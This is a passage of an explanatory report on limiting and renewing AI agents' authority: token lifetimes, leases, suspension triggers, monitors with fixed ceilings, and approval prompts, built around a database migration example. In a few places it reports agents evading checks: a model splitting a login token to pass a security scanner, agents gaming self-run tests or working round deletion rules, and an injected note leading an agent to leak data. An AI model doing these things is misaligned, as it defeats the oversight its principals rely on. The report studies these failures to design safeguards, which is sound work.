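A time limit is the easiest limit to enforce, because the software needs only a clock, and it works even if the manager has left the company. A limit on uses suits repeated jobs. The shop owner with the monthly paper order could approve twelve orders instead of an open-ended series. But if the agent ordered only when stock ran low, twelve orders might last five years, so a limit on uses often needs an expiry date as well.

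Ending each grant when its stage of the task ends would help the migration most. On Monday the manager would approve only the copying, and would approve the deletion once the copies matched. The lawyers' order would then arrive before anyone had authorized a deletion. A separate program should compare the records to decide whether the copying is finished, because an agent relying on its own report could wrongly report a successful copy and move on to the deletion.

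Ending a grant when the task is complete works well if the task has a clear finish, as in Santos-Grueiro's coding trials, where a monitor withdrew access once the tests passed. An instruction to "keep the customer records tidy" has no such finish. A principal can also combine several limits, with the grant ending at whichever comes first.

### How tokens and leases expire

Many online services control a program's access through OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. A typical arrangement for a long task works like this:

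1. The manager logs in to an authorization server, the program that issues tokens, and approves the agent's access.
2. The server gives the agent an access token that works for, say, an hour, and a refresh token that lasts longer.
3. The agent attaches the access token to every request. The database checks that the token is genuine, covers the request and has not expired.
4. Shortly before the hour is up, the agent sends the refresh token to the server and gets a new access token.
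5. When the refresh token expires or someone revokes it, the next refresh fails, and the agent loses access once its current access token runs out.

Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use a stolen one and how long an agent can keep working after a manager revokes its access. If a token lasts one hour and the manager revokes access 20 minutes after a refresh, the agent can continue for at most 40 more minutes, or less if the database checks each token with the server.

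*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, notes that a long task may outlast its first access token and so need a secure way to refresh it. With one-hour tokens, the 80-hour migration would need 79 refreshes. These would keep the credential valid without involving the manager, and nobody would have reconsidered the grant.

Ordinary OAuth permissions also express the other kinds of limit poorly. Surapani and colleagues point out that a permission such as "files.read" does not specify the task's purpose, how many times the agent may use it, or that it ends with the task. Some newer tokens can carry a time bound or a limit on uses. A service can check a time bound by reading the token, but to enforce a limit of three uses, it must also count uses across every machine that accepts the token.

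A renewable lease is a permission that lapses unless its holder renews it. Involving the manager in the renewals turns them into a check on the grant itself:

1. The manager sets outer limits for the whole task (80 hours, $4,000 and a list of actions) and a lease of, say, nine hours.
2. Before the lease ends, the agent reports its progress and asks for another.
3. The server checks the request against the outer limits, and the manager confirms that the company still wants the remaining work.
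4. The agent gets nine more hours, or whatever is left of the 80 if that is less.
5. If the manager refuses or doesn't answer, the lease runs out.

This helps most when only the manager knows about the lawyers' order, because the agent doesn't have to detect anything. The manager only has to remember the order when asked about the migration.

*The Agent Access Model*, a design by Silverlock published by the network company Cloudflare, proposes a similar scheme without the manager. The agent's credential expires no later than its task. Each renewal checks the task's original limits and any restrictions added since it began, and no renewal can restore a removed permission or extend the task's maximum lifetime. In Silverlock's example, an agent that compares a payment report with two ledgers every night gets ten minutes.

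These automatic renewals would not reveal that the principal had changed their mind. This hardly matters for a ten-minute job, because at the illustrative rate of one relevant change every 200 hours, the chance of a change in ten minutes is less than 0.1 percent. In an 80-hour job with the same kind of renewal, a change at any point during the 80 hours could go undetected.

### What lifetimes do current proposals set?

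According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI added its rule on agreed scopes to the Model Spec on September 12, 2025, comparing the model to a consultant working under a contract. The October 2025 version requires every scope to include a "shutdown timer". When the timer runs out, the model must stop acting until the user confirms a new scope. Sub-agents work under the same scope, so a model cannot get more time by delegating the job.

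OpenAI also suggests recording the scope in a partly structured form so that software can check and enforce it. Its sample record has five fields, which the migration manager might fill in as follows.

| Field | Possible entry for the migration |
|---|---|
| allowed_tools | Copy, compare and delete records |
| latest_time | Thursday, 17:00 |
| max_cost | $4,000 |
| tool_constraints | Delete only from the old customer table, and only after the copies match |
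| additional_details | The company wants a single customer database and has no further use for the old one |

A simple program can enforce latest_time and max_cost without judging what the manager meant. The reason for the task is at least as useful for spotting an outdated grant, but it would have to go in the free-text field, which only a person or a model can interpret. OpenAI does not say how long the timer should run, though its London travel example allows 24 hours. OpenAI also warns that a scope so narrow that it needs constant confirmation may train users to approve everything.

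The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, hosts several draft proposals for agent credentials. Anyone can submit a draft, and it lapses after six months unless someone updates or replaces it. *Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, March 2026), one of these drafts, describes a user who tells an agent to "Add something cheap to cart on Nov 11 night". The agent turns this into a formal rule and sends it to the shop's authorization server. The server shows the user a plain version of the rule, which allows items under $50 during a promotion that ends at 23:59. Once the user approves, the server issues a token that includes a signed record of what the user saw and confirmed. The shop then checks the agent's requests against the rule.

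The draft sets no standard lifetime. Its sample token lasts 13 hours 34 minutes, from 10:25 to 23:59. That expiry is sensible because the promotion that prompted the shopping ends at the same time. But the expiry depends on how the software interprets "night". Elsewhere in the draft, Liu and colleagues give 00:00 to 06:00 as a possible interpretation, which doesn't overlap with the sample token's lifetime. The sample rule also limits each transaction to $50 without limiting the total, so the agent could fill the cart with hundreds of cheap items before midnight.

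That draft expired on September 17, 2026. In July, largely the same group had published a broader proposal, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Its sample token has the same start and end times, but one sample rule also restricts the time of day, allowing purchases only before 18:00. A company could use such a rule to limit deletions to hours when someone is available to answer questions.

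The lifetimes in these examples range from ten minutes to 24 hours. They suit their jobs, but none is based on an estimate of how often the reasons for doing that kind of job change.

### Valid credentials for finished tasks

The database's check of the migration agent's token does not establish whether the company still wants the table deleted. Bucci and colleagues, writing for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, give the example that refreshing a token at 3 AM does not renew approval for a task set up at 9 AM.

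Ghost execution, the use of a credential that has outlived its purpose, can also undo later work. Suppose the migration agent finishes on Wednesday at 22:00, but its token is valid until Thursday at 17:00. On Thursday morning, an administrator restores the old table from a backup to settle a billing dispute. A leftover clean-up job then uses the token to delete the table again. The deletion passes every check, although the task ended the night before.

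The principle that a grant should end when its justification does is difficult to automate. Software can check whether an expiry date has passed, but it may not detect that a company's lawyers now need an old table the company had no further use for. A time limit is most useful for changes that no system can detect. As Bucci and colleagues note, it also leaves an organisation with fewer old grants to track and revoke.

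Some proposals would give the task its own record. In *Mission-Bound OAuth*, the authorization server keeps a lasting "Mission" record and issues tokens from it. The mission can outlast any single token. It can also end while tokens are still valid, if the business purpose has ended. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), an IETF draft that expires in February 2027, also has an optional layer for governing agents, and its June version included procedures for approving, logging and completing a mission.

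Ending the record does not necessarily stop the agent. According to *AAuth Now Has a Mission Layer*, whether the agent stops depends on how long the tokens last, whether services support revocation and how the agent's software runs. If a company issues eight-hour tokens and closes a mission at 14:00, the agent may still be working that evening. Somebody also has to close the mission, and the migration manager could forget to do that as easily as forget to revoke the grant.

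### Choosing the interval

Suppose each renewal costs c, counting the time the principal spends on it. Renewing every T hours then costs c/T per hour. Relevant changes arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour, and each does h of damage per hour until the next renewal reveals it. A change is equally likely at any point between renewals, so on average it goes unnoticed for T/2 hours. The total cost per hour is therefore about

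c/T + λhT/2.

A longer interval makes the first part smaller and the second part larger. The total is lowest where the slope, −c/T² + λh/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2c/(λh)).

The two parts are equal at that interval. Engineers use a formula of the same form to decide how often to save the progress of a long computation.

Suppose a renewal costs $20 of the manager's time, λ is 0.005 as before, and an agent with an outdated grant wastes $100 an hour, perhaps on servers for a cancelled project. The best interval between renewals is then about 9 hours. Splitting the 80-hour migration into nine equal leases would require eight renewals, costing $160, and leave about $175 of expected damage. With no renewals, the expected damage would be about $1,400.

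The table shows how the best interval changes if one assumption is different.

| Assumption | Best interval | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 9 hours | $4.47 |
| An outdated grant does only $10 of damage an hour | 28 hours | $1.41 |
| The agent also waits three hours for each answer, at $50 an hour | 26 hours | $13.04 |
| Other safeguards immediately catch 80 percent of changes | 20 hours | $2.00 |
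| The manager approves without thinking half the time | 5 hours | $7.75 |

The formula's inputs will usually be guesses, but rough guesses are good enough. Because the formula takes a square root, a fourfold error in λ or h causes only a twofold error in the interval. Renewing twice as often as the ideal, or half as often, raises the total cost by 25 percent.

The last row shows the risk of applying the formula mechanically. If the manager misses a change half the time, the change goes unnoticed for one and a half intervals on average instead of half of one. The formula then gives a shorter interval, but more frequent renewals would probably make the manager even less attentive. It would be better to make each renewal easier to answer properly, or to rely more on events that suspend the grant early.

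The formula also assumes that changes are equally likely at any hour of the day or night. If nine-hour leases start at 09:00 on Monday, the first ends at 18:00 and the second at 03:00, when the manager is asleep. If nearly all changes happen in office hours, a daily renewal at 17:00 makes more sense, because it can catch the day's changes before the agent works for another 16 hours with nobody at their desk.

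The same calculation can set an end date for standing permissions. Suppose a personal agent reorders $30 of baby formula every month, the family's needs change once a year on average, and each renewal takes attention worth $2 to a parent. The best interval is about 38 days, so the agent should ask at roughly every order. That is reasonable for one permission, but with fifty like it the parent would get more than one request a day, and it would be better to review several together.

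### A separate check before the deletion

The formula assumes that damage builds up steadily, as it does when an agent wastes money by the hour. A deletion does all its damage at once. Suppose that wrongly deleting the customer records would cost $50,000, a tenth of the figure used earlier. If the last check was s hours before the deletion, the expected loss is

$50,000 × (1 − e^(−λs)).

With λ still at 0.005 and the deletion at hour 60, the loss depends heavily on when the manager last confirmed the grant:

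- With no check since hour 0, the expected loss is about $12,960.
- With renewals every nine hours, the last one falls at hour 54 and the expected loss is about $1,480.
- With a check at hour 56, four hours before the deletion, it is about $990.
- With a check just before the deletion, it is close to zero.

So the interval that was best for steady damage still leaves an expected loss of almost $1,500 on this one step. The expected loss reaches $20 about five minutes after the last check, so a $20 check is worth making if the last one is older than that. Getting the same protection from renewals alone would take one every five minutes for 80 hours, or about 960 renewals costing $19,200. Keeping the nine-hour leases and adding one check before the deletion is far cheaper. Other irreversible steps, such as publishing a document or making a large payment, need their own checks for the same reason.

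An approval's age should be counted from when the person gave it, even if the agent asks about it later. If the agent asks at 20:55 and the answer is a message the manager sent at 17:00 approving the deletion, the approval is nearly four hours old. Even with a fresh answer, there will always be a small gap between the approval and the action. Bucci and colleagues note that a revocation and a request can cross in transit, so the lawyers' order could arrive seconds after the manager says yes.

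Hour 56 is Wednesday at 17:00, when the manager is about to go home. If changes happen only in office hours, a check at 17:00 is nearly as good as one at 21:00, because little is likely to change in between. The agent could also hold the deletion until Thursday at 09:00, when the manager is back and the grant has eight hours left.

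## Which changes should suspend a grant before it expires?

Renewing a grant every nine hours is an inefficient way to catch changes that come once every 200 hours on average. About 96 percent of renewals would interrupt the manager only to confirm that nothing had changed. Changes would also nearly always fall between renewals. In the migration, the manager would renew the grant at hour 27, the lawyers would forbid the deletion at hour 29, and the agent would continue until hour 36, when the next renewal would first give someone a reason to mention the ban.

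A trigger is an event that suspends a grant until someone checks or renews it. It can take effect within seconds of a change, and it adds no work while nothing changes. The hard part is deciding which events should be triggers.

### A fixed ceiling and a list of survivable changes

Zhang and Zhang gave a formal answer in July 2026 for changes to the agent and to the setting in which it works. In their model, a separate program called the monitor holds the grant and checks every action that could affect anything the grant protects. The principal fixes three things at the start:

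- The ceiling, B, is the set of all effects the grant could ever allow. An effect combines a type of action with what it touches, such as deleting rows from the old customer table. Nothing that happens during the session can raise the ceiling, so a higher one takes a new grant.
- The starting authority is the part of the ceiling that the agent can use immediately.
- The "transition envelope" is a list of the kinds of change that the grant may survive.

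As the work goes on, the agent's software proposes how much authority should be active. It can reduce the agent's authority freely. To increase it, or to swap one permission for another, it needs evidence of a kind that the grant specified in advance, such as a passed test. The monitor then removes anything above the ceiling:

active authority = proposed authority ∩ B.

The migration agent might start with permission only to copy and compare records. It would gain permission to delete the originals once the copies matched, but the billing records would stay off limits however well it performed.

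The monitor also checks each change it observes against the list of survivable changes. If the change is not listed, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is well below the ceiling. Suppose the software's operator switches the migration to another company's model on Tuesday. The new model tries only to copy records, which the grant allows, but the manager approved a different agent. The monitor therefore suspends the grant and the copying stops, unless the grant listed a change of model as survivable.

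Evidence that an agent can produce itself is a weak basis for security, since an agent that runs its own tests may be able to arrange a pass. Zhang and Zhang accept such evidence as a way to avoid giving a careless agent too much authority too soon, but against an agent under an attacker's control, the only guarantee is the ceiling on its authority. To prevent such an agent from deleting anything on its own, the grant would have to require something the agent cannot produce, such as a person's signature. Zhang and Zhang also object to schemes that remove the last limit from an agent with a good record, because an agent that can build up the record can remove the limit.

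An agent's authority also tends to increase over time, because the evidence it has earned doesn't expire. Zhang and Zhang suggest withdrawing any permission the agent has not used for a set number of steps.

### Six classes of change

The model sorts the changes that a monitor should watch for into six overlapping classes.

| Class | Example in the migration | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | The operator changes the model, its instructions or its stored memory | Reassess the agent, and continue only if the grant allows this kind of change |
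| Capability | The agent gains network access or a new credential | Work out what the agent can now do, then cut its authority or ask for a specific grant |
| Delegation | The agent hands the checking to a second agent | Give the second agent less authority, and only for that sub-task |
| Task or phase | The agent finishes checking and is about to delete | Require a separate check before the new phase's permissions become active |
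| Trust context | The agent saves text from a support ticket as a rule for later use | Record where the text came from, and review it before any serious step |
| Enforcement | Someone turns off logging or loosens an approval rule | Block further action until someone with higher authority approves the change |

A change in one of these classes does not always require new approval. If the agent reads a web page to answer one question, the grant is probably unaffected, but if it stores the page's advice as a standing rule, it may act differently from then on. A simpler rule that ended the grant whenever anything in the agent's state changed would end it after almost every harmless update. If only a change to the list of tools ended the grant, it would stay in force when the agent moved from testing code to publishing it, which can happen with the same tools.

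A context reset or compaction belongs to the first class. Zava recommends treating the first turn after either one as a new session for permissions, and forcing a reset in a test system to see what the agent does next.

None of the six classes covers the lawyers' order. On Tuesday at 15:00 the agent has the same model, tools, memory and phase as it had at 13:00, but the company's reason for wanting the records deleted has changed. The check before the deletion phase could still catch the problem, but only if it involves asking someone who knows about the order or looking at a record of it.

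### What the containment theorem proves

Zhang and Zhang prove that every protected effect an agent causes falls within a ceiling that the user set, however much the agent changes along the way. The proof needs four assumptions:

1. The agent can cause a protected effect only through an action that the monitor has admitted.
2. The effects an action really has are among those the monitor checked.
3. All active authority, including any passed to other agents, stays within a ceiling set by the user.
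4. The agent cannot alter the monitor.

Let Eff be the effects an action really has, Req the effects the monitor checked, and P the active authority. For each action the monitor admits,

Eff ⊆ Req ⊆ P ⊆ B.

The first step is assumption 2. The second step holds because the monitor admits an action only if all the effects it checked are active. The third step is assumption 3. Assumption 1 extends the result to every protected effect, because there is no other way to cause one.

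Assumption 2 is the hardest to meet in practice. Zhang and Zhang describe software that loads a new network tool without informing the monitor. The agent then runs a permitted local test whose output now goes to an outside server. The monitor correctly applies its rule to the information it has and admits the test, and the agent can repeat this any number of times. No program can predict everything an agent with a command line might do, so a safe monitor has to overestimate what the agent could do and will block some harmless actions.

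The theorem does not show that an action still serves the principal. Deleting the old customer table is below the ceiling because the manager asked for it, so the theorem would still hold if the agent deleted the table at hour 60 in defiance of the lawyers. Zhang and Zhang state this limit. They add that the theorem does not show that the user would accept the current agent, or that information cannot leak through a combination of permitted steps, such as reading a secret and then sending a message. They also give no general method for choosing the ceiling.

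### Checking each new subgoal

Agents on long tasks make up subgoals as they go, and each step of a bad plan can be permissible on its own. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must find out why a software release failed. The agent is allowed to select an unreviewed version of the program and to redirect customers' traffic, but not to send customers to an unreviewed version. Suppose it replaces its goal with "production responds" and skips the review. A check of one action at a time would allow both the selection and the redirection.

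Their October 2026 proposal checks the plan as well as the actions:

1. The principal approves a structured contract that sets out the permitted sequences of actions, the forbidden outcomes, the resources, any outstanding obligations and the condition for finishing.
2. To add, replace or delegate a subgoal, the agent submits it with evidence that everything it could lead to stays within the contract.
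3. A separate checker returns one of four answers: allow, deny, indeterminate or reauthorize. "Reauthorize" means that the evidence relies on an old version of the policy or the facts. Only "allow" lets the subgoal go ahead.
4. The checker tests each protected action again just before it takes effect.

If the policy or a fact the contract depends on changes, the system suspends the whole run and cancels its earlier clearances. The run can resume only after the checker has tested the plan against the current policy and facts. Resuming doesn't always involve the principal, but any change to the contract does.

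Zhu and Wang tested the design on 48 pairs of cases. In each pair, one run stayed within the task and the other drifted out of it. Their system completed all 48 legitimate runs and allowed no forbidden outcome in the drifted ones, denying 43 and sending 5 for reauthorization. A simple list of permitted actions let 33 of the 48 drifted runs reach a forbidden outcome.

A stronger check, which examined the agent's full history and its whole proposed sequence of actions, prevented every forbidden outcome but still let 11 drifted runs finish, including all five that relied on an out-of-date clearance. Even a thorough check of a plan will miss a change unless it also tests whether the facts behind the plan are current.

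These results show that the checker works as designed, but they don't measure how often real agents drift. Zhu and Wang wrote both the cases and the rules that defined the right answers, and no language model did the planning. Only five cases involved an outdated clearance. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since the checker typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond per subgoal. Writing the contract is harder, because the principal must approve it in a fixed vocabulary that covers every relevant action and fact. The migration contract would need an entry for the legal status of the records, and someone would have to keep that entry current. The system also handles only one principal and cannot undo an action that has taken effect.

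In *When One Task Becomes Another*, Soto (2026) argues that a material change to a task should require fresh approval from outside the agent. An agent can keep a legitimate goal while inventing workarounds that exceed its authority. For example, an OpenAI model split up a login token to get past a security scanner while still working on its assigned task. If the agent judges whether a workaround is acceptable, its pursuit of the goal may determine the answer, so Soto wants the surrounding system to decide.

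The difficulty is deciding what counts as a material change. The migration agent doesn't need to notify anyone if it finds a table locked and retries an hour later, but it does if it plans to rewrite the database's access rules. Zhu and Wang's checker could separate these cases by allowing subgoals that are demonstrably within the contract and referring the rest to a person. Neither proposal alone would necessarily catch the lawyers' order, because the deletion has been part of the task since Monday.

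### Getting outside news to a running agent

A company can connect outside events to a grant by sending revocation signals between services, by writing conditions into the grant, or by checking the current status before each irreversible act.

Security services already exchange signals of this kind. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending other services a signed message when, for example, a user's session ends or a credential changes. A company would have to define its own event for a legal hold, which is an order to preserve records that a court case may need. The signal could then work as follows:

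1. The lawyers enter the hold in the company's register.
2. The register sends a signed message to the server that manages the agents' grants.
3. The server finds every grant that covers the affected records and suspends the permission to delete them.
4. The database refuses the next deletion, and the agent receives the reason.

The server also has to reach any other agent or scheduled job that received its authority from the first agent. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), how much a signal can prevent depends on how far an operation has got. The company can cancel a deletion that is still in a queue. If the agent has sent the request but received no reply, the system should record which authorization the agent used and that the outcome is unknown, so that later decisions can take into account that the deletion may already have happened. If the agent has emailed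 the records to an outside contractor, suspending the agent's access will not bring them back.

A condition in the grant can cover the same event without a signal. The manager could write "stop if a legal hold is issued", which a technician might turn into a rule that denies any deletion while the register lists a hold on the table. *Why Authorization Is the Hard Problem in Agentic AI* recommends this approach, with each delegation limited by purpose, conditions and duration. A policy engine, a program that applies written rules, checks every proposed action against current facts. A one-time permission is too crude because an agent keeps revising its plan after permission is granted.

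Conditions for suspending a grant have to be specific enough for software to test. "Stop if a legal hold is issued" works if there is a register the software can check, but "stop if the company no longer needs this" requires judgment. The principal also has to think of the event in advance.

In the same proposal, the agent receives a denial as information it can use to make a new plan. This is useful if the agent responds by copying another table first, but risky if it looks for a way around the rule. If the rule blocks only the "delete" command, the agent might overwrite the table with blank rows. The condition should therefore cover any action that would destroy the records, whatever command the agent uses.

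The system runs a status check immediately before an irreversible step to see whether the permission is still valid. An automatic check takes far less effort than asking the manager, so it can precede every such step. But the agent should not decide whether to run it. When Santos-Grueiro gave agents a tool for checking whether their authority had changed, several of the models used it in at most half of their runs, and having it made little difference to what they did. It is safer for the database to run the check itself and refuse the deletion if the permission is no longer valid.

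The check and the action should also form a single step, so that no hold can arrive between them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes the same technique for a shared purchase limit. The system checks the remaining quantity and reserves it in one step, so two agents cannot both buy the last item.

### Triggers for the database migration

Four triggers would cover the three variants of the migration. Each would suspend only the permission to delete, so the agent could keep copying and checking.

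| Trigger | When it takes effect | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The register shows a legal hold on any of the customer records | Tuesday at 14:00, if the lawyers enter the order at once | The lawyers using the register |
| A message about keeping the customer records reaches the task's mailbox or ticket queue | When the message arrives | Software that recognises what the message is about |
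| The agent is about to start deleting | Wednesday at 21:00 | The manager being available to confirm, and remembering the order |
| The manager's account closes or the manager changes jobs | When the personnel department records it | The company naming someone else to decide |

If the agent has access to the lawyers' notice, the second trigger suspends the deletion on Tuesday, even if the agent reads the notice but doesn't see why it matters. If only the manager knows about the order, the third trigger helps, because it prompts the manager to think about the deletion. The first trigger would also help if the lawyers had used the register, but they may have telephoned instead. The fourth trigger applies when the manager leaves, and it prevents the third from sending its question to an abandoned account.

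The message trigger will cause the most false alarms, since a colleague's message such as "please keep the customer records tidy" might set it off. By the earlier cost estimates, triggers that immediately caught 80 percent of changes would save about $198 over the 80 hours, enough to pay for nine false alarms at $20 each. A trigger that went off every hour would cost far more than it saved.

Some changes would set off none of the four. Suppose that on Tuesday a former customer decides to sue the company, and her solicitor's letter will arrive on Friday. The manager would stop the deletion if he or she knew, so the grant is already outdated. But no register lists a hold, no message has arrived, and the manager would answer "yes" in good faith if asked on Wednesday evening. Asking more often would not help, because nobody at the company knows about her decision yet. Keeping a recoverable copy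 of the table for a few weeks would help, because the data could be restored after the letter arrives.

### How eight coding agents store approvals

A trigger can suspend a permission only if the system has recorded which task the permission belongs to. Many coding agents do not record this when a user approves a command. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) examined the source code of eight coding agents to see what each one records.

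| Agent | What it stores | Does an approval carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | The opening words of the command | Yes, to later tasks, sessions and projects |
| Gemini CLI | The command's name without its details | Yes, to later tasks and sessions |
| Goose | The name of the tool | Yes, to later tasks and sessions |
| OpenCode | The exact command | Yes, but only within the same project |
| Cline | A setting for each type of capability | The setting governs later actions, not past approvals |
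| Continue | A setting for each tool | The setting governs later actions, not past approvals |
| OpenHands | A temporary approval | Only within the same conversation |
| Aider | Refusals, matched to the question it asked | It stores no approvals to carry over |

Some of these approvals cover much more than the user saw. If a Gemini CLI user permanently approves a command that changes the access settings of one file, the program stores only the command's name, "chmod". It can then change the settings of other files without asking.

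Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly approvals accumulate by giving agents ordinary tasks and counting how many later actions no longer needed approval. In Goose, approvals from one task covered every later action in the test that would otherwise have needed one. In Gemini CLI, the share was 12 percent after one task, 44 percent after two and 84 percent after 64. Codex and OpenCode match commands more narrowly and reached only 12 and 11 percent after 64 tasks. Leftover approvals made attacks on agents more likely to succeed, and narrower matching reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

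An approval that ends with its task cannot cause this problem, but users have to approve the same routine commands in every new task. Zhang and colleagues suggest storing each approval with the facts that made it reasonable and asking the user again if those facts change. They don't specify which facts an agent should store. Codex's stored rule doesn't include the task, the project or the reason for the approval, so Codex can't tell from the rule when that reason no longer applies.

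## How should an agent ask for renewed approval?

Suspending a grant helps only if someone then makes a real decision about it. In the migration, asking the manager to approve the deletion achieves nothing if they tap "yes" without reading the request, as people who receive many such requests often do.

### How carefully do people read requests?

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which ask before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97 percent of the agent's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, and a user who read the prompts carefully would approve them too, so the figure does not prove that users were careless.

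Anthropic also reported a more direct test, in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was about to replace most of these prompts with an automated reviewer and was justifying that change. The testers were also working in a practice environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, so they may have been less careful than people working on their own projects. But low stakes do not easily explain why they became worse at reviewing the prompts, because the stakes were the same at the fiftieth prompt as at the first.

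People describe their own behavior similarly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 107 software practitioners, in which 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not.

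Part of the problem is how agents ask for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that an agent that asks about everything can be less safe than one that asks selectively, because reviewers tire. This result comes from a model, not from tests on people. Yan's experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) suggests that asking less often is not enough by itself. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task.

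| How participants gave permission | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| They decided on every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| An AI model decided which actions to ask about | 10.0 | 54% |
| They set rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 40% |

The AI model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved 46 percent of the resulting prompts. Participants who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and users might welcome some of the unrequested actions. Even among people who decided on every action, 88 percent let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

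### Why do people reject plans more often than actions?

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users rejected 39 percent of these plans, compared with 3 percent of requests for a single action. They may have read the plans more closely, but there are other explanations.

One reason is that rejecting a plan is easy and useful. According to the product's documentation, Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the user rejects a plan by choosing "No, keep planning" and telling the agent what to change, so many of the rejections were probably requests for a revision. Users also often choose to plan first, so they may already expect to discuss the work.

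A plan also contains many actions. If a user had an independent 3 percent chance of objecting to each step, the chance of objecting to at least one step in a plan of n steps would be

1 − 0.97^n.

This reaches 39 percent at about 16 steps, without the user paying any more attention to each one.

Finally, developers may have stronger opinions about what a plan covers. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or took a wrong direction, but only 34 percent said they did so when it was about to run a risky command. Anthropic did not plant dangerous steps in plans, so nobody knows whether users would catch more than 13.6 percent of them.

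Asking about plans still seems better for outdated approvals. A change such as the lawyers' order affects whether the manager wants a whole stage of the work done, and reading "delete the old customer records" is more likely to remind the manager of the order than reading a line of database code.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that works this way. Before the agent can use an instrument, a person approves a card showing which samples it may touch, the objective, the number of injections allowed and the method. The software then checks every later step against the card without asking again. This takes little of the person's time, but the approval can still go out of date. In the migration, the agent would need to show the manager the remaining plan again before the deletion. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*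 (2026), the coding agent Devin does something similar, asking for approval of its plan and again when it submits the finished code.

Experimental evidence also supports asking partway through a task. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise simulated agents that made planted mistakes while shopping, editing images and playing a cooking game. Participants checked the work only at the end in one version and at earlier points in the other. An algorithm chose those earlier points by weighing the time each check takes against the time needed to find a mistake and redo the work after it. The earlier checks reduced task time by 13.54 percent, and 81 percent of participants preferred them.

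The agents in this experiment made errors, but nobody's wishes changed. The algorithm also assumes that once a user confirms a step, everything up to that point stays correct. However, the lawyers' order can make a plan wrong after the manager has confirmed it.

### What should a request contain?

A request for renewed approval should tell the principal:

- what they originally authorized, and when
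- what has changed since
- what the agent will do next
- which effects nobody can undo
- what choices they have

The best evidence for including this much comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In one of its scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks harmless unless the person reading it knows what is in the file.

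Eighty people in four groups each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each group saw a different version of the prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the original instructions and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
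| The same facts, with a sentence stating the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The benefit of adding the summary sentence is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, it lowered harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval ranged from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise. People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests and took twice as long as with the short description. These drawbacks are acceptable for one deletion, but not for hundreds of routine commands.

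In this experiment, the agent's history contained everything needed to spot the problem. When an authorization is out of date, the principal may be the only one who knows the decisive fact. The agent therefore also has to ask about events it cannot see, and the experiment did not test whether such a question works.

### Two requests at hour 59

It is Wednesday at 20:00, an hour before the planned deletion, and only the manager knows about the lawyers' order. A poor request would be:

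> Run DROP TABLE customers_old? Yes / Yes, and don't ask again / No

This identifies the action exactly, but only for someone who knows database commands. It mentions neither Monday's instruction nor the fact that the deletion is permanent, and the easiest way to clear it from the screen is to press "Yes". A better request would be:

> Should I delete the old customer records at 21:00 tonight? On Monday at 09:00 you asked me to copy the records to the new database, check the copies and then delete the originals, all by Thursday at 17:00. All 212,000 copies match. I found no order to keep the originals in the project mailbox or the legal-hold register, but a decision made by phone or in a meeting would not appear there. Since Monday, has anyone told you that the company may need the originals? Deletion is permanent and will also erase the history of changes to each record, which the new database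 does not hold. You can delete the originals tonight, keep them for now and decide tomorrow, cancel the deletion but let the rest of the migration finish, or name someone else to decide.

The question about the past three days matters most, because it prompts the manager to try to recall the kind of fact that would make the instruction outdated. The line about the change history could also help, because a manager who believes the copies are complete may see no conflict with the lawyers' order.

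If the agent itself had read the lawyers' notice, it should open its request with that notice and explain that the lawyers would have to lift the order before anyone deletes the records.

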